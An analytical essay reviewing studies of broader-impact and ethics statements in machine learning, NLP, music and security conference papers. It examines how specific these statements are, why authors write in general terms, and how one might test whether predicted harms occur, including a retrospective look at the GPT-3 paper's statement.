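These statements seem to offer little compared with what Hecht and colleagues had asked for, but authors had previously written almost nothing about their work's possible harms. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and rated how fully it addressed the work's negative potential.

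In 98 of the 100 papers, the authors did not mention possible harms. In one they mentioned harms without discussing them, and in another they discussed them. No paper received the top rating, which required as much detail as authors normally give to technical implications. Pairs of raters scored 40% of the papers separately and reached substantial agreement, so the result is unlikely to reflect one person's standards. The 98 included papers on face-swapping, video synthesis and identifying people in images, even though other researchers had already studied the dangers of deepfakes and facial surveillance.

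Birhane and colleagues describe the discussion in the remaining two papers as mostly abstract. They cite, for example, authors who acknowledge "possible unwanted social biases" but do not examine their own model's biases. The last sentence of the denoising statement has the same weakness, so vague writing about harm did not begin with the requirement.

Authors had written little about benefits to society either. 68% of the papers did not mention any societal need, and only 15% explained how the work would help to meet one. This does not quite fit the complaint by Hecht and colleagues that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, because influential machine learning papers mostly advertised technical qualities. For example, 84% of the papers promoted efficiency, which was also the most common theme in the table of 2020 statements above. Many authors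 who had to write a statement in 2020 were probably not used to writing about society at all.

The rise from 2% of papers that mentioned any harm to 24% of statements that raised bias, a single topic, is large, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers and skipped the technical sections, while Nanayakkara and colleagues sampled all accepted papers and read only the statements. Some of the statements that raised bias may have presented the work as a way to reduce it. Interest in AI ethics was also growing, so authors might have written more about harm in 2020 even without the rule. The older papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample explain little of the rise. Even if half the sample came from 2018 and 2019 and included both papers that mentioned harm, the rate for those two years would be only 4%.

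None of these differences seems big enough to explain the whole increase. Nine in ten authors wrote something in a section they would otherwise have had no reason to include, and some, like Spence, described a specific harm to a specific group. The requirement therefore almost certainly put more discussion of harm into print. It is less clear whether it also raised the quality of that discussion. On the scale that Birhane and colleagues used, the polygenic-score statement would probably count as a discussion and the denoising statement as a mention. Rating a random sample of the 2020 statements on that scale would show which kind the requirement mostly produced.

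## Have later rules produced more concrete statements?

There is little sign that later rules have produced more concrete statements. When NeurIPS made the statement optional in 2021, most authors stopped writing one. Where a checklist is used, every author answers it, but often only with "no" or "not applicable". Authors in AI music do name harms specific to their field, though this may be due more to the subject than to the rules. Researchers have also coded later statements differently from those of 2020, so there is no single measure of the change.

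### NeurIPS after the requirement

In 2021, NeurIPS asked authors who discussed societal impact to concentrate on the negative side. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues used software to search that year's accepted papers and found statements in 768 of them, or 33%. In 2020, about 1,700 papers, or about nine in ten, had included an attempt at one. The number fell even though NeurIPS accepted more papers in 2021.

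The software may have missed some discussions of societal impact, because it searched for only five phrases, such as "societal impact", and an author can describe a danger without using them. Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers it had not flagged and found no such discussion. But the sample was small. If one in five of the unflagged papers had contained a discussion, there would still have been a 7% chance of finding none in 12. Even then, only 46% of all the papers would have discussed societal impact, about half the 2020 level.

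The median statement in the main text was 113 words, over 20 words shorter than in 2020. The 2020 figure includes one-line opt-outs, which lower the median, so the drop among statements that discussed impacts was probably larger. Part of the drop may reflect the instruction to concentrate on negative impacts.

### Whose problem is it?

Liu and colleagues read 340 statements together to work out categories, then coded a random sample of 231. They wanted to know whether authors seemed to think they had any control over the harms, and who authors expected would deal with those harms. Liu and colleagues did not report how many authors named an affected group or a timeframe. Those counts would show whether statements had become easier to check since 2020.

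| What authors wrote | Share of the 231 statements |
|---|---|
| Described positive impacts | 36% |
| Warned about misuse or use outside the intended setting | 18% |
| Described malicious users | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce the harm | 11% |
| Said theoretical work has no societal impact | 7.8% |
| Put a way to reduce the harm into practice | 2.2% |

Authors who described malicious users repeatedly mentioned deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. One team mentioned biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues point out that these dangers differ enormously in severity, and that authors who consider only malicious users will miss the harm done by well-meaning ones. For example, a hospital might harm patients by trusting a faulty diagnostic tool.

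Many authors treated the harms as someone else's responsibility. Some told practitioners to take "care" without saying what to be careful about. Others left the problem to future research or attributed it to their whole subfield. A team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, wrote that clustering methods in general may have fairness and privacy issues, and that it did not expect its own paper to add to them.

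This isn't always an evasion, because somebody who adapts a clustering method to patient records will know more about the patients than the method's inventors do. But the inventors know where the method fails, and a useful warning would include that. Unlike "Use with caution," the warning "Check the results separately for patients with short medical histories" gives a hospital something to do.

Some of the 2021 statements were more specific than that. One team working on image denoising, the subject of the vague 2020 statement by Xie and colleagues, warned that its noise model might not fit real images if the noise fell outside a particular family of probability distributions. An engineer could test for this. However, the passage Liu and colleagues quote from the later paper describes a software fault without identifying anyone it would harm.

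A statement can also be precise about a harm but vague about the remedy. One team warned that people could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. It then said that someone should ensure that nobody could use the method for any purpose with negative social impacts, an instruction no one could carry out. By contrast, another team, which hoped to work with hospitals, warned that an attacker might recover private patient data and listed technical settings that would lower the risk, such as a deeper network.

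### What ethics reviewers wrote about the same conference

NeurIPS published some of its ethics reviews in 2021, which lets readers compare the problems authors identified with those found by people appointed to look for them. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public reviews, covering 50 papers. About 70% raised issues that called for ethical judgement, such as discrimination, privacy or the use of a questionable dataset. Another 22% concerned compliance with policy, such as missing details about the approval of research on people or animals.

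Some of the reviewers named who might use a technology and what they might do with it, while many authors had written only of "malicious" actors. One reviewer wrote that a tool for converting one voice into another might help white supremacists to harass people. Another noted that marketers and the police would be interested in a method for identifying individuals from a few of their decisions. The reviewers said no more than the authors did about how likely these uses were.

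Reviewers recommended steps to reduce harm in 27% of reviews, while authors proposed such steps in 11% of statements. The comparison favors the reviewers, because they saw only papers that someone had already flagged. The ethics reviews of another 215 papers stayed private because the conference rejected the papers, and those reviews may have contained the most serious concerns.

In about 15% of the reviews, ethics reviewers also argued in some form that a problem belonged to the whole subfield. One accepted that people could misuse a type of image generator, but thought the concern was not specific to that type and so was no reason to reject the paper. Another said that responsibility for using two questionable datasets should not fall on a single set of authors. That seems fair to the authors, but if reviewers give every paper in a subfield the same answer, nobody has to describe the harm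 properly.

### Ethics sections in language research

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. It encourages authors to add an ethics section. Benotti and Blackburn (2022) classified 90 of these sections from the ACL's 2021 conference. They checked each section for who would benefit, who might be hurt if the technology worked or failed, and whether the harm would fall mainly on marginalised groups. This comes closer to measuring concreteness than counting topics does, and it would distinguish Spence's warning about polygenic scores from the 2020 denoising statement.

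A larger study, *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), collected 1,580 ethics sections from 2022 and 2023. The share of articles with an ethics section rose from 14% to 23% between those years. Two annotators sorted the text into categories, with substantial agreement, and a section could fall into several. In 2023, 67% of the sections contained a disclaimer, 40% listed ethical concerns, 37% described precautions the authors had taken, and 27% gave advice.

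In the disclaimers, authors stated that their work raised no concerns, that they had followed the ACL's code of ethics, or that they had paid their annotators fairly. Fair pay concerns how researchers behaved during the project, so disclosing it doesn't help readers learn what the finished system might do to people.

The most common concerns were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact. Misinformation became more common in 2023, possibly because language models had become widely available. Otherwise, the list is similar to the one from NeurIPS 2020. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that authors often described the problems only as "potential" or "possible".

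They also asked 200 people about their concerns. About a quarter of the respondents who did not work with language technology mentioned unemployment, which appeared in only ten of the 1,580 ethics sections. The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that the papers' authors overlooked a likely harm. The respondents were considering language technology as a whole, while each author was considering one paper, and a new method for parsing sentences may not eliminate any jobs. The survey also reached people through social media and mailing lists, so its respondents may not be typical of the public.

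The study's own ethics statement shows how easily an author can miss a specific risk. Karamolegkou and colleagues reported participants' consent, the licence for their data and their modest use of computing power, and foresaw no major risks. But they had also suggested that automated analysis of ethics statements could help policymakers, and had found that language models often mishandle negation. When one team wrote that it foresaw no significant harm and that its work protected privacy, three of the four models listed privacy among the team's ethical concerns. Such a tool could lead a policymaker to believe that researchers had reported problems when they had said there were none.

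### 73,922 checklist answers

The ACL also has a compulsory checklist of 23 questions. Its Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) published the answers for all accepted papers in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) used software to extract 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. A manual check of 71 papers found only three errors.

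One checklist question is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" According to Jinnath and Zhao, 53% of authors dismissed the risks. But they examined only 223 "no" answers among the 1,809 main-track papers, so most of the 53% probably chose "N/A", which authors don't have to explain. An "N/A" answer doesn't show whether an author looked for risks and found none or never considered them.

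The remaining 47% is best read as an upper limit on the share of papers that discussed harm to people. Authors who answer "yes" have to say where the discussion is, and some pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters. Far more authors reported discussing limitations than reported discussing risks.

Authors who answered "no" to any of the detailed questions were supposed to explain why. In the main track, about 45% of the explanations were missing or no longer than ten words. Jinnath and Zhao call these poor or bad-faith answers, which is harsh, since they judged them only by length and acknowledge that a short answer can be adequate. Missing explanations are harder to defend, and 17% of authors who answered "no" to the risk question gave none.

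There were also signs of carelessness. In 15.5% of main-track papers, the authors gave at least one pair of contradictory answers, such as saying that they had not used or created any data, code or models and then that they had documented them. The risk question does not depend on an earlier answer, so it cannot produce this kind of contradiction, but people who fill in the rest of the form carelessly may not have given it much thought either.

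A short answer can explain who is exposed to a risk, how, and what the researchers did about it. Jinnath and Zhao wrote in their ethics section that their dataset leaves out authors' names but includes paper titles, which a reader could use to identify the authors. They considered the risk limited because the papers were already public, and they reported only overall results to avoid singling anyone out. Dening and colleagues answered "N/A" on the 2026 NeurIPS checklist and described no risk. These two cases are illustrations rather than a sample, but they suggest that a checklist allows concrete answers but does little to encourage them.

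### Authors answer the question they are asked

Music researchers have tried both optional and compulsory statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR). ISMIR's 2024 conference gave authors an optional extra page for ethics, which 37 of 133 papers used. The statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020. Eight of the 37 did not meaningfully discuss ethical implications, and six of those said only that an ethics board had approved the project.

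The other 29 statements named harms that were often specific to music. Thirteen raised copyright infringement, eight the loss of work for artists and other music professionals, seven the misappropriation of musical cultures, and five the imitation of people's voices. Labour appeared in 28% of these statements, compared with 6% of the 2020 NeurIPS sample. The subject matter may have made these statements more specific, because a researcher who builds a system that writes songs can easily picture a songwriter. The later date may also have contributed, since commercial song generators had attracted tens of millions of users by 2025.

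Some statements still name a harm without explaining it. Barnett and colleagues complain that some authors say only that their training data are biased. They prefer a statement by Thickstun and colleagues, who explained that a model trained mostly on Western music will tend to complete a piece according to Western rules of composition. A composer working in another tradition could check this by giving the model an unfinished piece.

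Barnett and colleagues also reviewed 25 prominent papers on music generation, including the one by Thickstun and colleagues. Thirteen had an ethics statement. Seven of the thirteen discussed the effect on artists' livelihoods, but only two raised copyright infringement, and none of the 25 papers mentioned the environment. One team had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify and used its statement to argue that this was legal.

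The conference on New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) made an ethics statement compulsory, and 49 of its 50 AI papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. But NIME asked authors to cover funding sources, conflicts of interest, participant consent and animal welfare, along with any other information that would put the research in an ethical context. Most authors covered only the specific items listed. Some discussed wider ethical questions elsewhere in their papers, so their ethics statements alone understate how much they considered ethics.

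Computer security has also tried making ethics sections compulsory. In 2024, when none of the four leading security and privacy conferences required one, 22% of their papers used ethics-related vocabulary. One of the four, USENIX Security, made the section compulsory for 2025 and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers about this and other policies.

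More than half of the twenty interviewees said that ethics sections helped them to reflect. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference. But two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section, and a former program chair said of the rule that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Hantke and colleagues warn that people who care about ethics were probably more willing to be interviewed, so these shortcuts may be more common than two in twenty. The study did not assess the sections themselves, and authors who reflect at length can still write vague ones.

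Several interviewees wanted a template like the NeurIPS checklist, so that authors would know what to write. Barnett and colleagues want NeurIPS to move away from its checklist, which they call "long and tedious" and think makes ethics look like bureaucracy. Both views are reasonable, because researchers who have never written about ethics need some structure, but people stop reading the questions once they have filled in the same form many times.

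### ICML's ready-made sentence

ICML requires an impact statement but accepts a stock sentence, which says that the work has many consequences without naming any. This gives critics nothing specific to refute, whereas they could refute the opt-out that NeurIPS suggested in 2020 by describing a single foreseeable consequence.

There does not seem to be a published count of how many authors use the sentence. Searching for the exact words would be easy, but it would miss authors who paraphrase it. For example, *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Image Super-Resolution* (Qu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns low-resolution images into sharp ones. Its impact statement says that any societal consequences of this kind of work "apply here", but doesn't name any.

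The paper contains material for a better statement. Qu and colleagues write that a competing type of model may generate unrealistic details, and that their own system can add things that were not in the original image if one of its settings is too high. They also compare how well different methods restore the colours of traffic lights and the text on signs. If the police used such a system on blurred camera footage, it might produce a sharp but wrong number plate, and an innocent driver could come under suspicion.

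### Optional, compulsory and checklist formats

The table sets the formats side by side. The last column mixes different measures, because researchers asked different questions about each conference.

| Venue | Format | Papers with a statement or answer | What authors wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Compulsory statement | About 90% attempted one | 64% of sampled statements named who would be affected |
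| NeurIPS 2021 | Optional statement, plus a checklist | 33% had a statement | 11% of sampled statements proposed a way to reduce the harm |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional page | 28% | 22% of all papers discussed ethical implications |
| NIME 2024 and 2025 | Compulsory ethics statement | 49 of 50 AI papers | Mostly funding, consent and sources of data |
| EMNLP 2025 | Compulsory checklist | All | At most 47% of papers discussed risks |

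The two NeurIPS rows make the fairest comparison because they cover the same conference a year apart. They show clearly that far fewer authors write about societal impact when they don't have to. They are much weaker evidence about the statements' quality, because NeurIPS also changed its instructions in 2021 and gave its ethics reviews more weight. The other conferences differ in subject as well as year. By 2024, the press had reported widely on deepfakes and on chatbots that make things up, so authors might have named more harms under any rule.

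An optional statement probably attracts authors who already have something to say. At ISMIR, 29 of the 37 who used the extra page discussed ethical implications. The other authors write nothing, so readers cannot tell whether they looked for harms and found none or never looked. Compulsory statements reach authors who would not have thought about harm unprompted, and who may have the most to learn, but they also produce more filler.

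Because EMNLP published its checklist answers, anyone can find the papers whose authors said they had not discussed risks, and ask why. The answers also distinguish authors who admit to leaving out a discussion from those who think the question doesn't apply to them, at least when they fill in the form carefully. But a tick doesn't describe the harm, so readers still depend on what the authors wrote in the paper.

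Nanayakkara and colleagues recorded whether authors in 2020 said who their work would affect and when. With fairly little work, researchers could apply the same two tests to random samples of papers from NeurIPS 2021 and ICML 2026, counting papers with no statement as failures. This would show whether a rule that produces fewer statements also produces fewer checkable predictions.

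## Why do authors write in general terms?

Many authors lack the time and knowledge to describe a harm precisely, and conferences give them little reward for trying. Clearer instructions could help with some of this, but they wouldn't help the inventor of a general method predict who will use it or for what.

The most direct evidence comes from asking researchers. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 people about the NeurIPS requirement, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to the conference. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, half professors and half doctoral students or postdocs. Nine of the 20 worked mainly in AI or related areas.

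Neither group of participants is representative of the field. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through mailing lists, chat channels and social media, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about the rule. Do and colleagues chose researchers whose work had led, or could lead, to systems that the public uses. These researchers can probably picture consequences more easily than theorists can, so the problem may be worse across the field than their difficulties suggest.

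### What the rule might achieve and what could go wrong

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the NeurIPS rule with older ways of overseeing research, such as the university boards that review studies on people and the impact sections in grant applications. They grouped the possible benefits under four headings:

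- **Anticipation:** authors might notice an application or a technical risk early, while there was still time to prepare for it.
- **Action:** other researchers could look for fixes, policymakers could pass laws, and the public could put pressure on companies.
- **Reflection:** authors might come to choose different projects.
- **Coordination:** people could compare statements to see where the field agrees about a risk.

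Most of these benefits depend on detail. Authors may reflect even when they write a vague sentence, but a legislator cannot act on a warning that a method may lead to "biases or failures".

Prunkl and colleagues also saw a risk that authors might write uninformative or overly speculative statements, or understate dangers and give readers a false sense of security. They thought the rule might irritate researchers, divide them politically, or suggest that ethics is something to add at the end. It might even trivialise the subject by implying that someone can foresee a technology's consequences in a paragraph.

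They traced these risks to seven causes: the difficulty of the task, a lack of guidance, an unexplained purpose, an opaque review process, time pressure, pressure to stress benefits, and cognitive biases such as motivated reasoning. They drew the list largely from experience in other fields. The survey and interviews provide some evidence on most of these causes among computer scientists.

### Frankness earns little

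More than three-quarters of the survey respondents who had submitted papers believed that reviewers ignored the statements, and nearly 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them. Authors have no reason to research a statement they think nobody will read, and not knowing how reviewers will react gives them a reason to keep it bland. Most of the respondents who had spent less than an hour on their statement had a paper accepted anyway.

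Some of the people Do and colleagues interviewed were equally sceptical. A doctoral student in computer vision said most reviewers would not seriously consider broader impacts when deciding on a paper. A professor called the statements a formality that researchers complete to get published.

Authors may also have reasons to avoid discussing serious harms. Prunkl and colleagues argue that researchers face pressure to emphasise benefits and may therefore choose minor risks that threaten nobody's interests. They expect the problem to be worse in companies, where an employer may fear lost sales or legal liability. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure whether this happens.

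Funding can have a similar effect. One interviewee had worked on a computer vision project that made it "easier for the NSA to spy on people", and had accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us". Someone in that position would find it awkward to describe the sponsor's purpose as a harm. *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (2026), a work-in-progress paper, introduces the word "sidepromising" for researchers' related habit of developing a harmful technology and justifying it by pointing to hypothetical future benefits.

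### Two hours at the end of a project

The great majority of the authors Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 of the 37 wrote it without help from outside the team. Two hours is enough to write down what the team already knows, but not to read the research on a particular harm or talk to the people it affects. Almost half said the task was not challenging, which may mean they hadn't attempted that kind of investigation. One admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it."

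Researchers who want to do more have to take the time from work that counts towards their careers. A machine learning professor told Do and colleagues that researchers tend to think, "I want to keep going [...] to get the results." A robotics professor said junior faculty do not have "enough oxygen to think about these issues".

The statement also comes late. All 20 interviewees thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively during their research. They did so when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Interviewees have less reason to exaggerate their neglect than their concern, so this finding is fairly credible.

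Writing the statement late makes it harder to be specific because the experiments are over. A team that first thinks of patients with short medical histories on the day of the deadline, for example, can only write that performance may vary, because it no longer has time to measure how often its diagnostic tool fails them. Authors may learn more after publication, but two interviewees who discovered consequences then found they could not revise their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work.

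### Nobody explained the purpose

Authors did not agree on what NeurIPS wanted. In the survey, 56% thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement, and some called it "too broad". An author who believes the aim is private reflection may think about the question but write little down.

Some authors may have written their statements only to get past the conference's checks, for which one inoffensive paragraph is enough. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned against using the statements as an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research, or to avoid desk rejection, in which a conference turns down a paper without a full review.

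### Who is supposed to know about society?

In *Consequences, Schmonsequences!*, Sturdee, Lindley and colleagues (2021) proposed a workshop on writing about negative consequences, arguing that authors aren't trained to think about their work this way and conference committees don't know how to ask them to. Some survey respondents said they did not feel qualified to address broader impacts, yet 16 of the 37 who had submitted papers were confident that their statement met the requirement. These results are compatible, because authors can satisfy a vague rule without knowing much about the harm.

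The interviews suggest that researchers often assume someone else knows how to spot problems. Several junior researchers relied on their advisers for this. Some professors believed that ethics courses had prepared students well, while a new faculty member felt "so incredibly ill-equipped". Others trusted their university's ethics board, but American regulations stop these boards from considering effects on society beyond a study's participants.

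Experts may struggle to assess risks outside their own field, as in an experiment with British grant applications described by Prunkl and colleagues. The funder asked nanoscience researchers to list any environmental, health or societal risks of their projects. Most named fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future societal impacts. In interviews, they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Applicants who considered larger impacts more fully had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

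The evidence from AI is similar but weaker. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) used software to find sentences about ethical values or social problems in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of about 102,000 papers from 2014 to 2024. On average, these made up 7.8% of the sentences in papers by computer scientists and engineers alone, and 20.9% in papers they wrote with social scientists or humanities scholars. The difference remained after Markus and colleagues allowed for the year, research area, team size and length of the paper.

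This does not prove that the extra expertise caused the difference, because a team that already wants to study a social problem is more likely to invite a social scientist. The count also includes sentences about useful applications, such as healthcare, so it doesn't measure how well authors identify harms. Computer scientists working without other disciplines wrote 71% of the counted sentences in 2024, up from 49% in 2014. They can raise social questions, but they may still lack the knowledge to describe accurately how a harm reaches people.

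### General methods and distant uses

Some survey respondents said their theoretical work was so far from any application that writing about its impact was speculative. Prunkl and colleagues agree that the effects of general techniques are hard to foresee, even for social scientists who specialise in such predictions. This difficulty would help explain why theory papers had shorter statements and more opt-outs in 2020.

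However, researchers may overestimate how far their work is from the public. Nearly all the researchers Do and colleagues interviewed considered their work too early-stage for misuse to do much harm, and none could say at what stage they would need to start investigating. Yet 18 of the 20 had already seen their research have unintended consequences. One team released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it, and the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The 18 cases show that these researchers' work was closer to the public than many of them assumed, though they are not evidence that serious harm is common. Some of the other consequences were minor, such as test users finding content inappropriate.

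Good intentions can have the same effect as distance. A professor of language technology said that worrying about negative consequences "doesn't make sense for me" because the research aimed to reduce an existing problem. But even a well-intentioned tool for detecting abusive posts can wrongly silence people.

### "Speculative fiction"

In 2020, a respondent to the NeurIPS survey complained, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Do and colleagues cite an earlier blog post, *Negative Potential in CS* by the computer scientist Eytan Adar, for the similar worry that impact statements contain "speculative fiction" and come too late in the research process. Adar published the post in 2018, the year Hecht and colleagues first posted their proposal.

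It is reasonable to worry that impact statements invite speculation, because authors with two hours, no training in social research and no particular application in mind have little to keep their predictions realistic. They can invent a dramatic story or write in general terms, which is safer. Hecht and colleagues pointed out that researchers already speculate about benefits, but that does not make predictions about harm any more accurate.

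Prunkl and colleagues argue that authors are well placed to anticipate applications and identify technical limitations because they know their own research and field in depth. This works better as a reply to Adar, although they did not write it as one. The argument is strongest for limitations, because authors who have run the experiments can report which inputs made their method fail instead of having to predict failures.

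Authors know less about what happens once their method is in use. The inventors of an image-denoising method may know that it sometimes erases faint structures, but not whether hospitals will use it, whether doctors will keep the original scans, or how often a missed structure would delay treatment. They could report the failure as a fact and mark clearly where they begin to guess. Someone who knows how hospitals work could then correct the guesses without doubting the reported failure.

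### What better instructions could change

When asked what would have helped them most, 92% of survey respondents chose examples of broader impact statements, and guidelines came second. Prunkl and colleagues recommend both, along with training and access to ethics experts. They also want conferences to explain the purpose of the statements and how reviewers assess them, award prizes for good ones, encourage authors to cite them, and publicly debate whether the rule is worth keeping. The table shows what instructions alone could change and what would remain.

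| Cause | What better instructions could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives to be frank | Explain how reviewers will judge the statement | Pressure from employers and funders, and little credit for good work |
| Little time | Save authors from having to work out the format | Deadlines, and the time it takes to investigate a harm |
| Late timing | Give authors questions to consider before their next project | Conferences still see only finished work |
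| Unclear purpose | State the aim | Very little |
| Lack of social expertise | Direct authors to research on known harms | Harms that nobody has studied, and poor judgement of which ones apply |
| Distance from uses | Ask when the method fails and who might use it first | Uses that nobody has thought of |

One drawback of examples is that authors can copy them. One survey respondent expected the statements to become routine once people could look at earlier papers for "inspiration". Prunkl and colleagues warn that guidance can be too limited, but also that prescriptive guidance may produce boilerplate. An example showing how an author traced a harm from a technical fault to a person would be more useful than a list of approved topics, since other authors would have to repeat the tracing for their own methods.

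Detailed guidance also depends on authors' willingness to use it. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) and *ARA* (2026) both concern the use of AI to check scientific papers, but they give different answers to the same NeurIPS checklist question about broader impacts. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* answers "NA" and states, "We don't see negative societal impact in this work." *ARA* answers "yes" and points to a discussion of what automated checks could mean for the "social contract" of peer review. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* presents a benchmark rather than a tool for reviewers, so its authors had less reason to discuss such effects, but they could still have mentioned that a faulty checker might wrongly accuse a scientist of an error.

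Clearer instructions would therefore most help authors who are willing to write something useful but don't know what the conference wants. They would do less for authors who expect no credit for the effort. To motivate those authors, conferences would have to change how they review and reward statements.

The distance between research and its applications would be the hardest cause to remove, because a conference can't tell authors which products will use their method. But it could at least ask them to describe the conditions under which the method fails.

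## Do the harms described in statements come about?

Nobody knows how often the harms described in impact statements come about, because nobody appears to have followed up a representative sample of statements. The available evidence is indirect. Some authors in 2020 named kinds of harm that later became common, but they missed others that proved very important. The closest studies to a test compare whole lists of risks with news reports and do not check individual predictions.

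### What a test would need

A researcher checking the statements would need predictions with dates, since a harm that has not occurred by 2026 may still occur in 2030. Authors rarely gave dates, and according to Nanayakkara and colleagues, those who mentioned timing typically only distinguished immediate effects from later ones. The researcher would therefore have to set one deadline for all the predictions, such as five years after publication.

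Checking whether the harms come about also requires a record of harms and a way to connect them to the research. A bank's software that wrongly refuses loans may combine methods from dozens of papers, and the bank may not say which. A researcher could link a paper to the harm whenever the software's developers used its method or code. That would show that the paper played a part, but not that the harm would have been avoided without it.

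A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. Suppose a hospital reads that a diagnostic tool fails on patients with short medical histories, and has doctors check those patients themselves. The prediction then looks wrong because no patient is harmed. To account for this, a researcher would have to ask users whether they changed anything because of the statement.

### Precision and recall

Precision (the share of predicted harms that occur) and recall (the share of actual harms that authors predicted) would summarise the results.

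In an invented example, a conference publishes 1,000 papers, and 20 of them contribute to a traceable harm. The statement names that harm correctly in 12 of the 20 papers and names no harm in the other eight. In 600 of the remaining 980 papers, the statement names a harm that never occurs.

- Recall = 12 / 20 = 60%
- Precision = 12 / (12 + 600) = about 2%

Of the 612 warnings, 98% were false alarms, but authors foresaw most of the harms that occurred. Which figure matters more depends on how much time a false alarm takes up and how bad the harms are. If someone spent ten minutes considering each warning, the work would take 102 hours, or eight and a half hours for each real harm. That would be worthwhile if the harm is wrongful imprisonment, but not if it is an irritating advertisement.

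Low precision also doesn't prove that authors were wrong, because most of them write that a harm "could" happen. An author who gave each of the 612 harms a 2% chance would have been almost exactly right.

In the example, 2% of the papers with warnings contributed to a harm, the same share as among all papers. This is a problem for defenders of the statements, because a reader looking for dangerous papers would have done as well by picking at random. The 12 correct statements might still be useful because they identify the kind of harm to expect. A researcher could test whether this took any insight by shuffling the statements among papers in the same research area. If the shuffled statements named almost as many of the harms, the authors were probably repeating warnings common in their area.

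Prevented harms could change the results a lot. Suppose 30 of the 600 harms failed to occur only because somebody acted on the warning. If the researcher counts those as correct predictions, precision rises to 42 out of 612, or 7%, and recall to 42 out of 50, or 84%. But defenders of the statements would need evidence of such cases.

If 2% of papers contributed to harm, a random sample of 300 would contain about six of them, which is too few to estimate recall. A study could better measure recall by tracing known harms back to papers, and precision by checking whether the harms described in a random sample of statements later occurred. The collection of all 1,898 statements from 2020 that Ashurst and colleagues published would work for both.

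### The GPT-3 statement in hindsight

The longest statement in that collection is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. Some of the team worked mainly on the ethical analysis, so the statement shows what a team can do with unusual effort. It covers misuse, bias and, briefly, energy use.

Brown and colleagues listed possible misuses of language models: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and the invented stories that con artists use to win trust. They monitored online forums where people discuss fraud and malware, consulted professional threat analysts, and found no successful misuse since GPT-2's release in 2019. They judged that the threat from less skilled criminals was "not immediate", but that much more reliable models could change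 this.

The list has proved fairly accurate. Essays written by chatbots are now a familiar problem for teachers. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) classified the 869 incidents that were in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, in January 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of them. But the scam they describe used deepfake videos, so the 15% only weakly supports a prediction about text. Brown and colleagues' judgement that the threat was "not immediate" is harder to assess, because they gave no date by which it might become serious.

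Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for bias by giving it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. For 83% of them, a male word was more likely to follow than a female one, and the lean towards men grew when the word "competent" was added. Words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often in the model's text about Islam than in its text about other religions. The researchers feared that such output would entrench stereotypes and demean people.

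Discrimination and toxic content was the largest category in the incident data, at 27%, so it was sensible to worry about bias. However, that category covers all kinds of AI. One of its incidents is an image search for chief executives in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll. GPT-3's lean towards male words is a proxy for harm, much like the hiring tool's error gap. Neither the tests nor the incident figures show whether GPT-3's associations led anyone to treat a person worse.

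Brown and colleagues reported how much computation it took to train GPT-3, but not the resulting emissions or water use. They noted that the trained model used little energy, about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to generate 100 pages of text. But at that rate, a billion people generating one page a day would use 4 million kilowatt-hours daily. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of news coverage from 27 countries, found that by 2024 journalists were writing about the carbon emissions, water use and mining behind AI. The GPT-3 statement doesn't identify anyone whom the energy use might hurt, so it contains no prediction of harm to check.

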